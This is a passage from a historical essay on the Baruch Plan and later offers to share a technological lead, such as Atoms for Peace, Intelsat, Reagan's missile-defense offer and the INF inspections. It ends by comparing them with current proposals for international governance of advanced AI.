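Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more causes than were needed to produce it. They list the trade-off between transparency and security, the problem of stages, weak support in both capitals, growing tension over Europe and Iran, and confused policymaking. They think clearer and better-informed policy would probably not have rescued the plan. But they also say the causes were interrelated, which weakens their case a little. If the problem of stages made the two sides distrust each other, and distrust made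 stages harder to agree on, then progress on one could have eased the other.

Other historians give more of the blame to the United States. Bernstein stresses American inflexibility, and Shils had already made that case in a 1948 article. He complained that the Americans never worked out a compressed timetable for bringing other countries under international control while the United States gave up its bombs. They could also have dropped their demand about the veto and offered a pledge not to use atomic weapons, like the existing ban on using poison gas.

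Friendly delegations wanted more flexibility as well. The Chinese delegate said he would vote for Baruch's resolutions but a unanimous decision might be preferable. The British delegate, Cadogan, said on the day of the vote that he had wondered whether different wording on the veto might have won everyone's support.

Shils argued that the United States could have made these concessions without giving up much and would then have known that it had tried everything, though he did not claim that they would have worked. He was just as critical of the Soviet delegates, who arrived with no worked-out program and often had to wait for instructions from Moscow. There is good evidence that the Americans were inflexible, but showing that this caused the failure would require evidence that Stalin would have responded to concessions, and the cables contain none.

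A more hopeful view is that the United States made its offer in the wrong way and too late. In a 1996 essay, reposted as Omnilogy's *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (2020), the American foreign policy writer James Chace argued that the two countries "might well have reached an agreement" if Washington had followed the approach of Stimson and Acheson. Before Hiroshima, Stimson had thought of the bomb as a "master card" for settling postwar disputes. Afterwards, according to the Department of Energy, he came to believe that unless the United States offered full partnership, the Soviet Union would begin "a secret armament race of a rather desperate character".

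By the time Stimson proposed this to Truman in September 1945, the race had already started, since Stalin had created the Special Committee in August. A direct approach would still have avoided the public contest at the United Nations, where both governments were playing to an audience. But Truman would have had to persuade Stalin to stop a project he had just made a top priority, even though the United States would keep its existing bombs.

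Bohr's approach is harder to dismiss because it came before Hiroshima had shown Stalin what the bomb could do and before he had committed to the crash program. If Roosevelt had told Stalin about the bomb in 1944, Stalin would have learned little that his spies had not already reported, but he might have taken the gesture as a sign of good faith. Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt thinking he had made an impression, but Roosevelt came to suspect that Bohr might be a security risk. Nobody tested the idea, so the case for it rests on guesses about Stalin.

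Goldschmidt helped to write the UNAEC majority's rejection of the 1947 Soviet proposals, but at the time he told colleagues in Paris that the proposals had raised the odds of an agreement from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty, and that this deserved serious study. Looking back in 1986, he thought that well-advanced talks might have led to an early non-proliferation treaty, with small arsenals in two nuclear powers and inspectors everywhere else, though he did not think that either country would have renounced the bomb in 1948.

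This is a weaker goal than the Baruch Plan, but a more plausible one because it would not have required Stalin to give up his bomb. Goldschmidt also saw the obvious objection that the Soviet leadership may have offered inspection only because its demand that the ban come first guaranteed a Western refusal. Other events were also making a universal ban less likely. In February 1947 the peace treaties with Italy, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria and Finland barred those countries from having atomic weapons, which Goldschmidt took as proof that nobody believed in a universal ban any more.

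### What better inspection could have changed

Zaidi and Dafoe end their discussion with five changes in circumstances that might have made agreement possible. To see how many of them depended on inspection, suppose that inspectors in 1946 could have found any secret plant without reporting anything else they saw.

The Soviet Union might have accepted being the junior power. Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors "might have chosen a more accommodating course toward the United States". Inspectors could not have brought about such a change of leadership. Beria, who was running the bomb project, would also have been among the likely successors.

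A treaty might have had a better chance if the United States and the Soviet Union had had fewer conflicts of interest in Europe and Asia. Better inspection of atomic plants would not have settled their disputes over Poland, Germany or Iran, and a crisis in any of those countries could still have wrecked a treaty while it was coming into force.

If the United States and the Soviet Union had been equal in both atomic and conventional forces, a symmetrical bargain would have been easier to find. But the Soviets had the advantage on land, and reliable control of atomic weapons alone would have made that advantage matter more, giving Washington another reason to hesitate. Inspectors who could count divisions without revealing where those divisions were weak might have made possible a wider agreement that also covered armies. Stalin's objection to lasting control of armies suggests that he would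 have resisted, though he may have been worried about the very leaks that such inspectors would prevent.

Leaders might have looked further ahead and feared an arms race more. Accurate information about Soviet progress would have corrected the belief in a long monopoly and made sharing more attractive. But the Americans needed it before they made their offer, and inspectors would have arrived only after an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe think early knowledge might instead have strengthened the case for a preventive attack.

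So inspection could have helped most with obstacles that are not on the list, above all the Soviet fear that inspectors would find targets and the American fear of a hidden plant. Removing those obstacles would have forced Stalin to choose, and his choice would have depended on why he wanted a bomb. If he wanted one whatever the Americans did, perfect inspection would have made the treaty less attractive, because he could no longer have signed it and cheated. If he wanted one mainly because he expected Truman to keep his, as Gromyko's remark allows, inspectors who could prove that the American bombs were gone would have answered part of his objection. The American stockpile was small enough in 1946 for inspectors to prove this, but Truman would still have had to agree to destroy it.

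## What happened to later offers to share a technological lead?

Later American offers were narrower than the Baruch Plan, and the two that drew in the most countries left the United States with most of its lead. President Eisenhower offered help with reactors, and the Kennedy and Johnson administrations offered part-ownership of a satellite network. Ronald Reagan's offer to share missile defense with the Soviet Union was closer in ambition to the Baruch Plan, but Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe it. Reagan and Gorbachev's 1987 treaty shared no technology, but it let American inspectors into Soviet missile bases, which Soviet governments had refused to do for decades.

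### Atoms for Peace

By December 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had tested atomic bombs. The United States still had far more bombs than any other country and a long lead in making enriched uranium, which many types of reactor needed. On 8 December, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly, Eisenhower proposed that the countries with atomic programs each give some of their uranium and bomb material to an international agency. The agency would store the material and find uses for it in medicine, farming and electric power.

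Eisenhower thought the main advantage of starting small was avoiding the "irritations and mutual suspicions" that came with any attempt to agree on worldwide inspection. Nobody had to give up a bomb or open a secret plant, so it mattered much less who went first.

The offer also reversed the reasoning of 1946. Goldschmidt recalls that the Western experts in the UNAEC had become completely convinced that peaceful atomic energy was too dangerous to leave in national hands. Six years after those experts worked out their plan, the United States was offering to help countries build national reactors. American secrecy had not stopped other countries from starting programs, and Congress loosened the 1946 law in 1954. If other countries were going to build reactors anyway, supplying them at least gave Washington some say in their use.

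The Soviet Union had rejected the Atomic Development Authority, but it joined the International Atomic Energy Agency when the agency opened in 1957. The new agency owned no mines or plants, and its inspectors had no right to enter Soviet weapons factories. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes a board that now has 35 members. Thirteen seats go to countries with advanced atomic technology, and the agency's members elect the other 22 for two-year terms. The board can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot punish anyone itself. Punishment therefore remains subject to the Council's veto, roughly as Gromyko had wanted in his dispute with Baruch.

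Eisenhower's idea of an international store of bomb material came to very little. Governments preferred to deal directly with a supplier, and the United States signed dozens of separate agreements to provide research reactors and fuel. Iran, Israel and Pakistan received American reactors this way.

In return, the buyer promised to use the equipment only for peaceful purposes and let inspectors check it. The inspectors usually came from the supplier's government at first, and later from the agency. They checked records, measured fuel and put seals on equipment. They had no right to look at anything the buyer had built by itself.

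Some early deals to share nuclear technology, including one with India, included no international inspection. In the 1950s Canada supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States provided the heavy water it needed to run. India promised to use the reactor peacefully. In May 1974 it set off a nuclear explosion with plutonium from the reactor and called the explosion peaceful.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

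The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, made the exchange more general. Countries that had not exploded a bomb before 1967 promised never to get one and accepted the agency's safeguards on all their nuclear material, wherever it came from. In return, they gained a right to share in peaceful technology and a promise from the five countries with bombs to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The five did not have to accept inspection or give up their weapons by any date.

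So the treaty asked the United States to share reactors but let it keep its bombs. Goldschmidt, writing in the 1980s, called the treaty fundamentally discriminatory and thought the arms race among the countries with bombs was continuing unhindered. He also noticed that unequal terms could become an argument for building a bomb. The peace treaties of 1947 had put atomic limits only on defeated countries, and about eight years later supporters of a French bomb were citing France's legal advantage over Germany.

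Most governments signed anyway, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and all three built weapons. The treaty benefited countries that did not want a bomb or could not afford one, because it also kept bombs from their neighbours. The Soviet Union had a reason to support the treaty that Stalin had lacked in 1946. It now had its own bombs and wanted to keep other countries, above all West Germany, from getting any.

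Iran is the best-known case of a member caught cheating. According to Wasil and colleagues, it began a secret weapons effort around the end of the 1990s. An Iranian opposition group exposed hidden plants in 2002, and the agency's inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. Shils had found the same weakness in how the Soviet proposals of 1947 dealt with undeclared plants. After learning how much Iraq had hidden, the agency had drawn up a protocol in 1997 that gave its inspectors wider access, but each country could choose whether to sign it.

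The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran, and in 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear program and accept closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. Either side could leave the agreement, and the United States did so in 2018, when the International Atomic Energy Agency was still reporting that Iran had kept its commitments. Iran kept complying for a time, then reduced its compliance as American sanctions tightened. In June 2025 the United States bombed Iranian enrichment plants.

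### Who supplies the fuel?

Most nuclear power stations need enriched uranium, and the machines that enrich it can enrich it further for use in a bomb. A country that imports its fuel is therefore easier to trust than one that makes its own, but it is also easier to put pressure on.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that imported fuel is worth 2 a year to a country and a bomb is worth 15. If the country would need imports for another ten years, being caught building a bomb would deprive it of fuel worth 20, so it doesn't build one. If it could make its own fuel after five years, it would lose only 10, and building a bomb becomes attractive. The example leaves out every other penalty, but it shows why suppliers were generous with fuel, which they could stop delivering, and reluctant to sell enrichment plants, because they could not take back the knowledge of how to enrich uranium.

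Buyers also saw that a supplier able to cut them off for cheating could do so over an unrelated quarrel. After its 1979 revolution, Iran stopped receiving American fuel for its research reactor. It had also bought a share in a French enrichment company but got no enriched uranium from it. Iranian officials have used both episodes to argue that Iran needs its own enrichment plants.

Governments have looked for a way round this since the 1970s, when the International Atomic Energy Agency studied regional fuel centres that several countries would share. In 2003 its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, suggested putting enrichment under multinational control, which would have revived part of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Countries with enrichment plants did not want to give them up, and those without suspected that the proposal was meant to keep them dependent on others for fuel.

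A fuel reserve did come into being. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American foundation, offered $50 million towards a stock of reactor fuel that the International Atomic Energy Agency would own, if governments put up another $100 million. They did, and the agency's board approved the plan in 2010 with no votes against and several abstentions. Kazakhstan, which had given up the Soviet weapons left on its territory, agreed to host the stock at a metal plant in the city of Oskemen. The store opened in 2017, and by the end of 2019 it held 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to start up one large power reactor. Russia had already set aside a similar reserve at Angarsk in Siberia.

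A member country can buy from the uranium bank in Kazakhstan if its normal supply fails for political reasons and its safeguards are in order. It does not have to promise never to enrich uranium. The bank's supporters needed this concession to get it approved, but it limits what the bank can achieve, because a country that wants enrichment as a route to a bomb can pursue it and still buy from the bank. The bank gives countries that complained about unreliable suppliers a backup, but it doesn't show whether their complaint was sincere.

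### Intelsat

In the early 1960s the United States was well ahead in communications satellites. The Soviet Union could put satellites into orbit, but only the United States had placed one in geosynchronous orbit, where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation. Western European countries had no rocket that could reach that orbit.

The American lead in communications satellites was worth little without foreign partners, because a satellite telephone call needs a ground station at each end, and the other end was usually in a country whose government owned the telephone network. The American government therefore had a commercial reason to share satellites that it had never had for sharing the bomb, which is worth more to its owner when nobody else has one.

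Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act in 1962, and the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat) started up as a private company on 1 February 1963. It was to build a worldwide satellite system with foreign partners. In August 1964, Comsat and organizations from other countries formed Intelsat, which began with eleven countries by the company's own count. Membership reached 19 within months and 109 by 1983.

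The preamble to the 1964 agreement offered every state access to the system (FCDO, 1966). States that invested would take part in its "design, development, construction" and ownership. In return, members put up capital, brought their telephone traffic to it and accepted the goal of a single global system, which discouraged them from building rival ones.

Each member's share of the investment depended on its likely use of the system, and votes were in proportion to investment. Comsat began with 61%. New members reduced the others' shares, but the agreement kept Comsat's from falling below 50.6%. Important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more of the vote than the largest member held.

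Comsat held 61% of the votes, so the other members could not pass anything without it, even if they all agreed. Its guaranteed minimum share kept this true however many countries joined. Comsat could not act alone on important matters, but it needed only 12.5 of the 39 percentage points that the others held. It also managed the system and awarded the contracts, most of which went to American companies.

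European governments accepted these terms because the agreement was temporary and they had no satellites of their own to bargain with. By negotiating as a group, they had won a promise of new talks, which opened in 1969 and led to a permanent agreement dated 20 August 1971. According to the United Nations' *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), it came into force on 12 February 1973, sixty days after two-thirds of the earlier members had joined it. Those members also had to hold two-thirds of the investment, so the new terms could not take effect until the United States agreed.

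The permanent agreement tied each member's investment share to its actual use of the satellites. No member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board, however much it had invested. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, whatever their share of the votes. Comsat could block the first route with its 40%, but it needed three other governors to help it block the second, so the United States had given up its veto.

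An international staff also replaced Comsat as permanent manager. By then, Congress and the State Department had had eight years to get used to the idea of sharing control, and Intelsat was making money. American industry still led in building satellites, so the United States could give up votes and keep most of the business. Comsat's investment share fell to about a quarter during the 1980s as other countries made more calls.

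Intelsat did not need to inspect its members intrusively, because it could see how much each one used the satellites, and a country that wanted a competing network would have had to launch satellites in public and find customers for them. Members could set up separate systems if they first consulted Intelsat about any serious economic harm to it.

The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat. It made few telephone calls to the West, so a formula based on traffic would have given it almost no votes. It already had its own rockets and satellites, so it did not need American ones. In 1971 it and its allies founded Intersputnik, which gave each member country one vote. It joined Intelsat only in the early 1990s.

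The United States shared the satellites but kept control of the rockets. When France and West Germany built their own communications satellite, Symphonie, they had to ask the Americans to launch it. Washington agreed on condition that it not compete commercially with Intelsat. French officials took this as proof that Europe needed its own launcher, and Ariane first flew in 1979. Britain had reacted in much the same way to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

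### Reagan's offer to share missile defense

In March 1983 Reagan announced a research program on defenses against ballistic missiles, later called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). The United States was ahead in the research, but nobody had a working system. The CIA's 1987 paper *The Soviet Negotiating Position on SDI* judged that Moscow trailed in most of the important technologies and had little confidence that it could compete in space-based defenses for at least the next ten years.

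The Soviet Union objected that a defense could help an attacker. A country that struck first and destroyed most of the other side's missiles might need only a modest defense to stop the few launched in retaliation. For this reason, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 had limited the United States and the Soviet Union to very small systems.

Reagan took the objection seriously. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1986), Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger's notes on a White House meeting of 6 June, records Reagan's suggestion that the Soviets come and watch the missile defense tests. Deployment would depend on eliminating all nuclear weapons, and the United States would share the defense with the Soviets and the world once it knew that it worked. Reagan wanted it for protection against a madman in some third country.

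After another meeting six days later, his staff wrote down his terms, which the State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces. Both sides could continue their research, and each would invite the other to observe its tests. Neither would deploy anything until they had agreed on cuts in ballistic missiles, and deployment would then proceed at the same pace as the cuts. Either side would share its system once tests showed that it worked. Secretary of State George Shultz liked the idea of such a treaty for a different reason. He thought it could "lock in SDI" for later administrations.

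Officials had trouble working out how to share a missile defense. In December 1985, Reagan's science adviser, Jay Keyworth, suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union jointly control defenses based in space. In July 1986, *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)* reported to Reagan that a group of officials had studied the idea and found it unsuitable, because it might let the Soviet Union secretly disable the system or learn how to design missiles that could get through.

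Any shared defense has this problem. A partner who understands the system well enough to rely on it also knows its weak points, while a partner who receives it as a sealed box has to trust the maker that it will work against the maker's own missiles. Reagan proposed getting rid of the missiles first, so that neither side would have any left to exploit the weak points. But then both countries would have to trust that all the missiles were gone.

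Poindexter also said that any other plan had to be verifiable, protect American intelligence sources, resist countermeasures and be consistent with American policy on technology transfer, which at the time denied the Soviet Union even much less sensitive equipment. Reagan had made Gorbachev an offer in a letter on 25 July, and in September his officials were still arguing about what it meant. Linhard (1986), in *Memorandum From Robert Linhard of the National Security Council Staff*, explained that Weinberger read the letter as proposing a single treaty, negotiated immediately, that covered everything. The White House staff read it as proposing an agreement that contained a second treaty, to be negotiated immediately but to take effect only under certain conditions. The staff's reading became the official guidance.

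### Gorbachev's reply at Reykjavik

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. The National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) records that on the first afternoon Reagan offered to sign a treaty committing the United States to share the benefits of strategic defense in conjunction with the elimination of ballistic missiles. Later he brought up the Baruch Plan, without naming it, as evidence of good intentions. He said the United States had been the only country with nuclear weapons and could have dictated to the whole world, but had offered to turn them over to international control. Gorbachev replied that he would like to turn to his next question.

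At the end of the session, Gorbachev said he could not take the offer to share seriously, since the United States was unwilling to give the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or even milk factories. He said that handing over high technology would be "a second American Revolution", and that it would not happen. Reagan said he would give up the project if he thought the benefits would not go to others. Gorbachev said he did not think the president knew what the project contained.

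Poindexter's list of conditions supports Gorbachev's doubts, though Gorbachev could not have seen it. Reagan's officials had told the president that any sharing must comply with the export rules Gorbachev was complaining about. Reagan could have made his promise more believable by relaxing those rules for something harmless, such as milk factories, before asking Gorbachev to rely on it.

The next morning, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), Reagan described the offer as a binding treaty to share research. He argued that the technology would threaten nobody because everyone would have it. Gorbachev said he could not agree to anything that weakened the ABM Treaty, because if the two sides were going to cut their missiles deeply, each had to be certain that the other was not acting behind its back. He wanted both countries to promise not to leave the treaty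 for ten years and to keep their research on defenses inside laboratories.

Gorbachev also denied that he was afraid of SDI. He had told Reagan the day before that it was of no military concern and that the Soviet response would be "asymmetrical", meaning that it would find cheaper ways to defeat SDI instead of building a matching defense. According to *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton 2006), his scientists had told him that extra warheads and decoys would be enough. But he refused to allow tests outside the laboratory, so he was probably more worried than he admitted.

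By the last afternoon the two governments had agreed on far more than expected. Each had proposed ten years of cuts. The Soviet text would have eliminated all strategic arms by the end of 1996, and the American text all offensive ballistic missiles. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for that session records Reagan saying it would be fine with him to eliminate all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev said they could do that, and Shultz said, "Let's do it."

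Reagan and Gorbachev could not agree on SDI. Gorbachev insisted that research and testing stay in laboratories. Reagan wanted to do whatever testing the ABM Treaty permitted, but the two countries interpreted the treaty differently. He had also promised the American public that he would not give up the program. Reagan said that they should not turn down an agreement over one word. Gorbachev answered that it was a question of principle, and the meeting ended.

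Neither of the American texts that Reagan asked Gorbachev to accept that afternoon included the commitment to share, which he had described that morning as a binding treaty. Both texts left either side free to deploy defenses after ten years. Reagan did say aloud that the United States would make its system available to the Soviet side "if it wants it".

In a television address the next day, Reagan called his offer to eliminate ballistic missiles "the most sweeping and generous arms control proposal in history" (*Address to the Nation on the Meetings With Soviet General Secretary Gorbachev*, 1986, reproduced by the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media). Weinberger was more bitter, saying at a later White House meeting that the Americans had offered ten years without deployment, plus sharing, and "were scorned" (State Department, *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*).

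Savranskaya and Blanton think that Reagan was sincere and that, if Gorbachev had accepted, the United States would have been under pressure to deliver despite fierce opposition from its military and foreign policy officials. Accepting would have been a gamble for Gorbachev, because the Americans would have gained the right to test outside the laboratory at once, while the sharing would have come only after ten years, for most of which Reagan would have been out of office. A Soviet adviser, Georgy Arbatov, told the American negotiators during the night session that their terms required "an exceptional level of trust".

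The Soviet position softened, and on 30 October the Politburo discussed allowing tests in the air and at test sites on the ground, but not in space. By then the White House was about to face a major scandal over secret arms sales to Iran, and the American military was warning that eliminating ballistic missiles would require much more spending on conventional forces. The United States never built the system Reagan had in mind, so it had nothing to share.

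### The inspectors of 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned a whole class of missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union had aimed at each other's side of Europe. Neither country shared a technology under the treaty, but it is relevant here because of its inspectors. The Soviet Union, which had the larger force, had to eliminate 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

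Gorbachev had told Reagan in Reykjavik that once they got down to specifics, the Soviets would want verification three times as much as the Americans. This was partly a debating point, but the logic is sound. A few dozen hidden missiles make little difference when each side has thousands, but they matter a great deal when both are supposed to have none.

At Reykjavik the Soviet Union accepted intrusive on-site inspection in principle, according to the Federation of American Scientists. It still treated a deal on intermediate-range missiles as part of a package that included SDI, but on 28 February 1987 it announced that it would sign a separate treaty. On 4 March the United States proposed a draft treaty with detailed inspection rules. By July the Soviet Union had agreed in principle to exchange data, let inspectors watch the destruction of missiles, and open its missile stocks and bases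 to them. History News Network's *Records show Gorbachev was willing to go much further than the Americans* describes Soviet records showing that Gorbachev would have made deeper cuts than Washington expected or could match.

Several things had changed for the Soviet Union since 1946. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons, and his leadership had come to doubt its generals' reasons for secrecy. In May 1987 a West German teenager landed a light aircraft beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace his defense minister. American satellites had been photographing Soviet territory for more than 25 years, revealing much of what Stalin's ban on foreign observers had hidden about the locations of factories and bases. The Soviet Union also had thousands of long-range warheads, so learning the layout of a missile base still did not put the United States in a position to attack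 it.

The treaty set up five kinds of inspection:

- baseline visits, to check that each side had declared its missiles correctly
- elimination visits, to watch the missiles being destroyed
- close-out visits, to confirm that a base had stopped all work on them
- a yearly quota of short-notice visits to declared sites
- a permanent watch at the gates of one missile factory in each country

The United States created an On-Site Inspection Agency for the work in January 1988, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Treaty, A New Agency*. Inspections began that July. In August the agency's director, General Roland Lajoie, took a team to a test range at Kapustin Yar, east of Volgograd, to see the first Soviet missile destroyed. Lajoie wrote in *The INF Treaty* that his inspectors had complete access during the preliminary inspection. The Federation of American Scientists later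 counted 452 inspections by the agency and 270 foreign teams it had escorted around American sites.

Inspectors kept a permanent watch at Votkinsk in Russia and at Magna in Utah. Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty permitted. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* notes that the Americans' work was more complicated than that of the Russians in Utah, because the two missiles were alike and the SS-25 was slightly larger. The Americans had to be sure that a truck leaving the factory was not carrying an SS-20 inside an SS-25. The treaty allowed up to thirty inspectors to live there. They could measure vehicles at the gate, scan them and open a few canisters each year, but they could not wander through the factory.

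These arrangements let each side learn what it wanted to know while keeping most other information private. The complete ban made this easier because any missile of a forbidden type was a violation wherever it turned up, as an unlicensed uranium mine would have been under the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. If the treaty had allowed each side a hundred missiles, inspectors would have had to keep count of them.

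Inspectors still could not search undeclared sites for missiles, and each government relied on its satellites for that. A secret force would have been hard to use, because the treaty also banned test flights, and missiles become unreliable after years without testing. The consultants of 1946 could not count on a similar safeguard for uranium, since a hidden stock of bomb material would have remained usable.

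The inspections lasted thirteen years, until 2001, and the treaty stayed in force after they ended. According to NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*, the United States complained of Russian violations from at least 2013 and withdrew in 2019. Americans had stayed at Votkinsk for some years under a separate treaty on long-range missiles, but the next treaty in that series, New START, dropped permanent monitoring of factories. Wasil and colleagues suggest cost and greater trust as reasons. After more than thirty years of letting inspectors in, Russia stopped New START inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later over Western support for Ukraine.

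### How the offers compare

The table lists the fuel bank separately from the wider bargain on reactors because the terms differ. For the INF Treaty, "lead" means the Soviet advantage in number of missiles.

| Offer | Could the holder withdraw it? | Did the holder keep its lead? | Was intrusive inspection needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Fuel and equipment yes, knowledge no | Yes in weapons; its lead in reactors shrank as others learned | Yes, at declared civilian plants in countries without bombs |
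| Fuel bank in Kazakhstan | Not by a single supplier, since the agency owns the stock | Yes; countries with enrichment plants kept them | Only the safeguards that buyers already accepted |
| Intelsat | Not easily after 1973, when it lost its veto | Kept most of it in satellites and rockets at first, but lost control of the network | No |
| Reagan's missile defense | Yes, at any time before the handover | Never shared; the system was never built | Yes, to confirm that the missiles had gone |
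| INF Treaty | Yes, with six months' notice | No, the Soviet Union gave up the larger force | Yes, at declared sites and one factory gate in each country |

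## What do current proposals for shared control of advanced AI take from 1946?

Most of these offers have a counterpart in proposals for advanced AI. Some writers want an international body with a monopoly on the most dangerous work, which was the central idea of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Others want the leading country to share ownership with partners, as the United States did with Intelsat. Still others want governments to limit AI development and check compliance by monitoring chips and data centers. No government has put any of these proposals into practice. By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, which is much less than Baruch offered.

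### Why writers on AI went back to the Baruch Plan

In spring 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three founders of OpenAI, proposed an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

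Writers on shared control of AI look to the years around 1946 because influential Americans seriously considered giving up their country's monopoly on the atomic bomb, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a rare historical moment. The bomb also rested on complex and fast-moving science, and many people in power thought it could end civilization. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that proposals that would normally look naive can become official policy in the right circumstances. *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a widely shared blog post that makes the same comparison, describes a country a few years ahead that offers to put a dangerous technology under international authority, and a main rival that refuses. The outline is right, but it leaves out that the Americans would have given up their bombs last and at no fixed date.

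Toby Ord drew a less hopeful lesson from the wartime bomb project. Soviet spies got past security at Los Alamos, and Hatz reports that Ord expects the key ideas of a secret AI project to leak at a similar rate. Rival teams would stay close behind, and the leader would have little time to work on safety. If Ord is right, a leader that waits for a clear monopoly before making an offer may have very little time to negotiate.

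### Where the analogy is weak

Zaidi and Dafoe list several ways in which AI differs from the bomb. Governments paid for and controlled atomic technology in its first decades, so Truman could offer to hand over plants that his government owned. Private companies do most AI development, so a president would need power over them before making a similar offer. Knowledge of AI is also more public and more international than bomb engineering was, and the barriers to entry are lower. A leader therefore has fewer secrets to trade, and inspectors would have more places to look.

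Verification is also harder for AI. Countries can detect nuclear tests and missile deployments from outside, and controlling the nuclear supply chain disrupts little other industry, whereas AI is already used throughout the economy. The consultants of 1946 could treat any unlicensed uranium mine as a violation because a mine had so few uses, but a data center, a building full of the processors that train and run AI systems, may be used for ordinary business.

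The last difference concerns strategic value. Once a country has enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after a surprise attack, more of them add little. If 200 surviving warheads are enough to deter an enemy, a country with 400 can let its rival have 2,000. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such point for AI, so a country that is behind may never be able to stop worrying about the gap.

Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that a country either has a nuclear weapon or it doesn't, and even an old, crude bomb changes its position in the world, while the value of AI is continuous. They mean this as an objection to copying nuclear policy, but the difference would ease one part of the 1946 problem, the final handover that could not be split into smaller steps. The leading country in AI could give a rival a system slightly better than the rival's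 own and see whether the rival keeps the agreement before taking the next step. This would fail if a small lead in AI let a country widen that lead quickly.

The political setting differs too. There has been no AI equivalent of Hiroshima to show people the danger, and the accident risks are more theoretical. Zaidi and Dafoe also thought in 2021 that the great powers' relationship was less zero-sum than in 1946. That now looks optimistic, since President Trump said in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins", where "SI" is short for "super intelligence", his term for AI.

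Hatz replies to critics of the analogy that much of the research does not depend on nuclear technology and AI being alike. Finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself useful. This is a fair defense of the research, but it does not support reviving the Baruch Plan as a treaty.

### What the proposals would ask of each side

The three kinds of proposal differ most in what the leader would give up and when. The table includes deterrence, which some writers prefer to any kind of sharing.

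| Proposal | What the leader offers its rivals | Who must move first |
|---|---|---|
| International body with a monopoly | A share in control of the most advanced systems | The leader's government, which has to gain control of its own companies; then every country, by declaring its data centers |
| Coalition led by the front-runner | Part-ownership and votes for partners; access to services for others | Partners, who pay in and drop rival projects before there is much to share |
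| Limits checked through chips and data centers | Its own restraint, and possibly chips | Every country, by declaring its chips; the leader then has the most to hold back |
| Deterrence | Nothing | Nobody |

### An international body with a monopoly

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) open their paper with the case of Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina drug company that used AI to search for toxic molecules. Within hours it had 40,000 candidates, many of them predicted to be far more toxic than the nerve agent VX. They argue that rules inside companies and professions reduce some risks but fail when someone gains more from a harmful act than they lose through others' disapproval.

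Current proposals revive the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control for the most dangerous technologies. Campaigners have since called for a "Baruch Plan for AI." An AI version of the Atomic Development Authority would do the most advanced development itself, and governments would treat any similar project elsewhere as a violation, whatever its purpose. According to Hatz, Emery-Xu and his co-authors admit that this would require countries to give up a good deal of sovereignty and that it has no modern precedent. They reply that new technologies may require solutions as large as those of 1946.

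An international AI body would have difficulty reproducing the Authority's clear warning signal. It would have to define which projects were advanced enough to be illegal and revise that definition as methods improved, and a forbidden project could share a data center with legal work. It would also face a version of the denaturing problem. If it gave countries weakened copies of its systems for peaceful use, anyone with a copy could try to train the dangerous abilities back in.

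Other writers doubt that governments would create such a body. The Carnegie Endowment expects several overlapping institutions, and Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a partial agency with targeted powers may be far more feasible than a single monopoly. The history of the International Atomic Energy Agency supports both views, since governments accepted the agency after rejecting the Authority. But the agency never controlled the weapons of the leading powers, so its success offers little guidance on how to restrain a leader in AI.

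*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the United States should concentrate on rules at home, because opportunities for international cooperation may be brief and a country with a working system of its own would be best placed to use them. This argument has some force for AI because private companies develop it, and an American president could not credibly offer to put their work under international control while his government had no authority over it.

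### A coalition led by the front-runner

Forethought, a research organization, has proposed an AI coalition modelled on Intelsat, whose first members were mostly American allies. Baruch's 1946 offer, by contrast, was open to the main rival, the Soviet Union.

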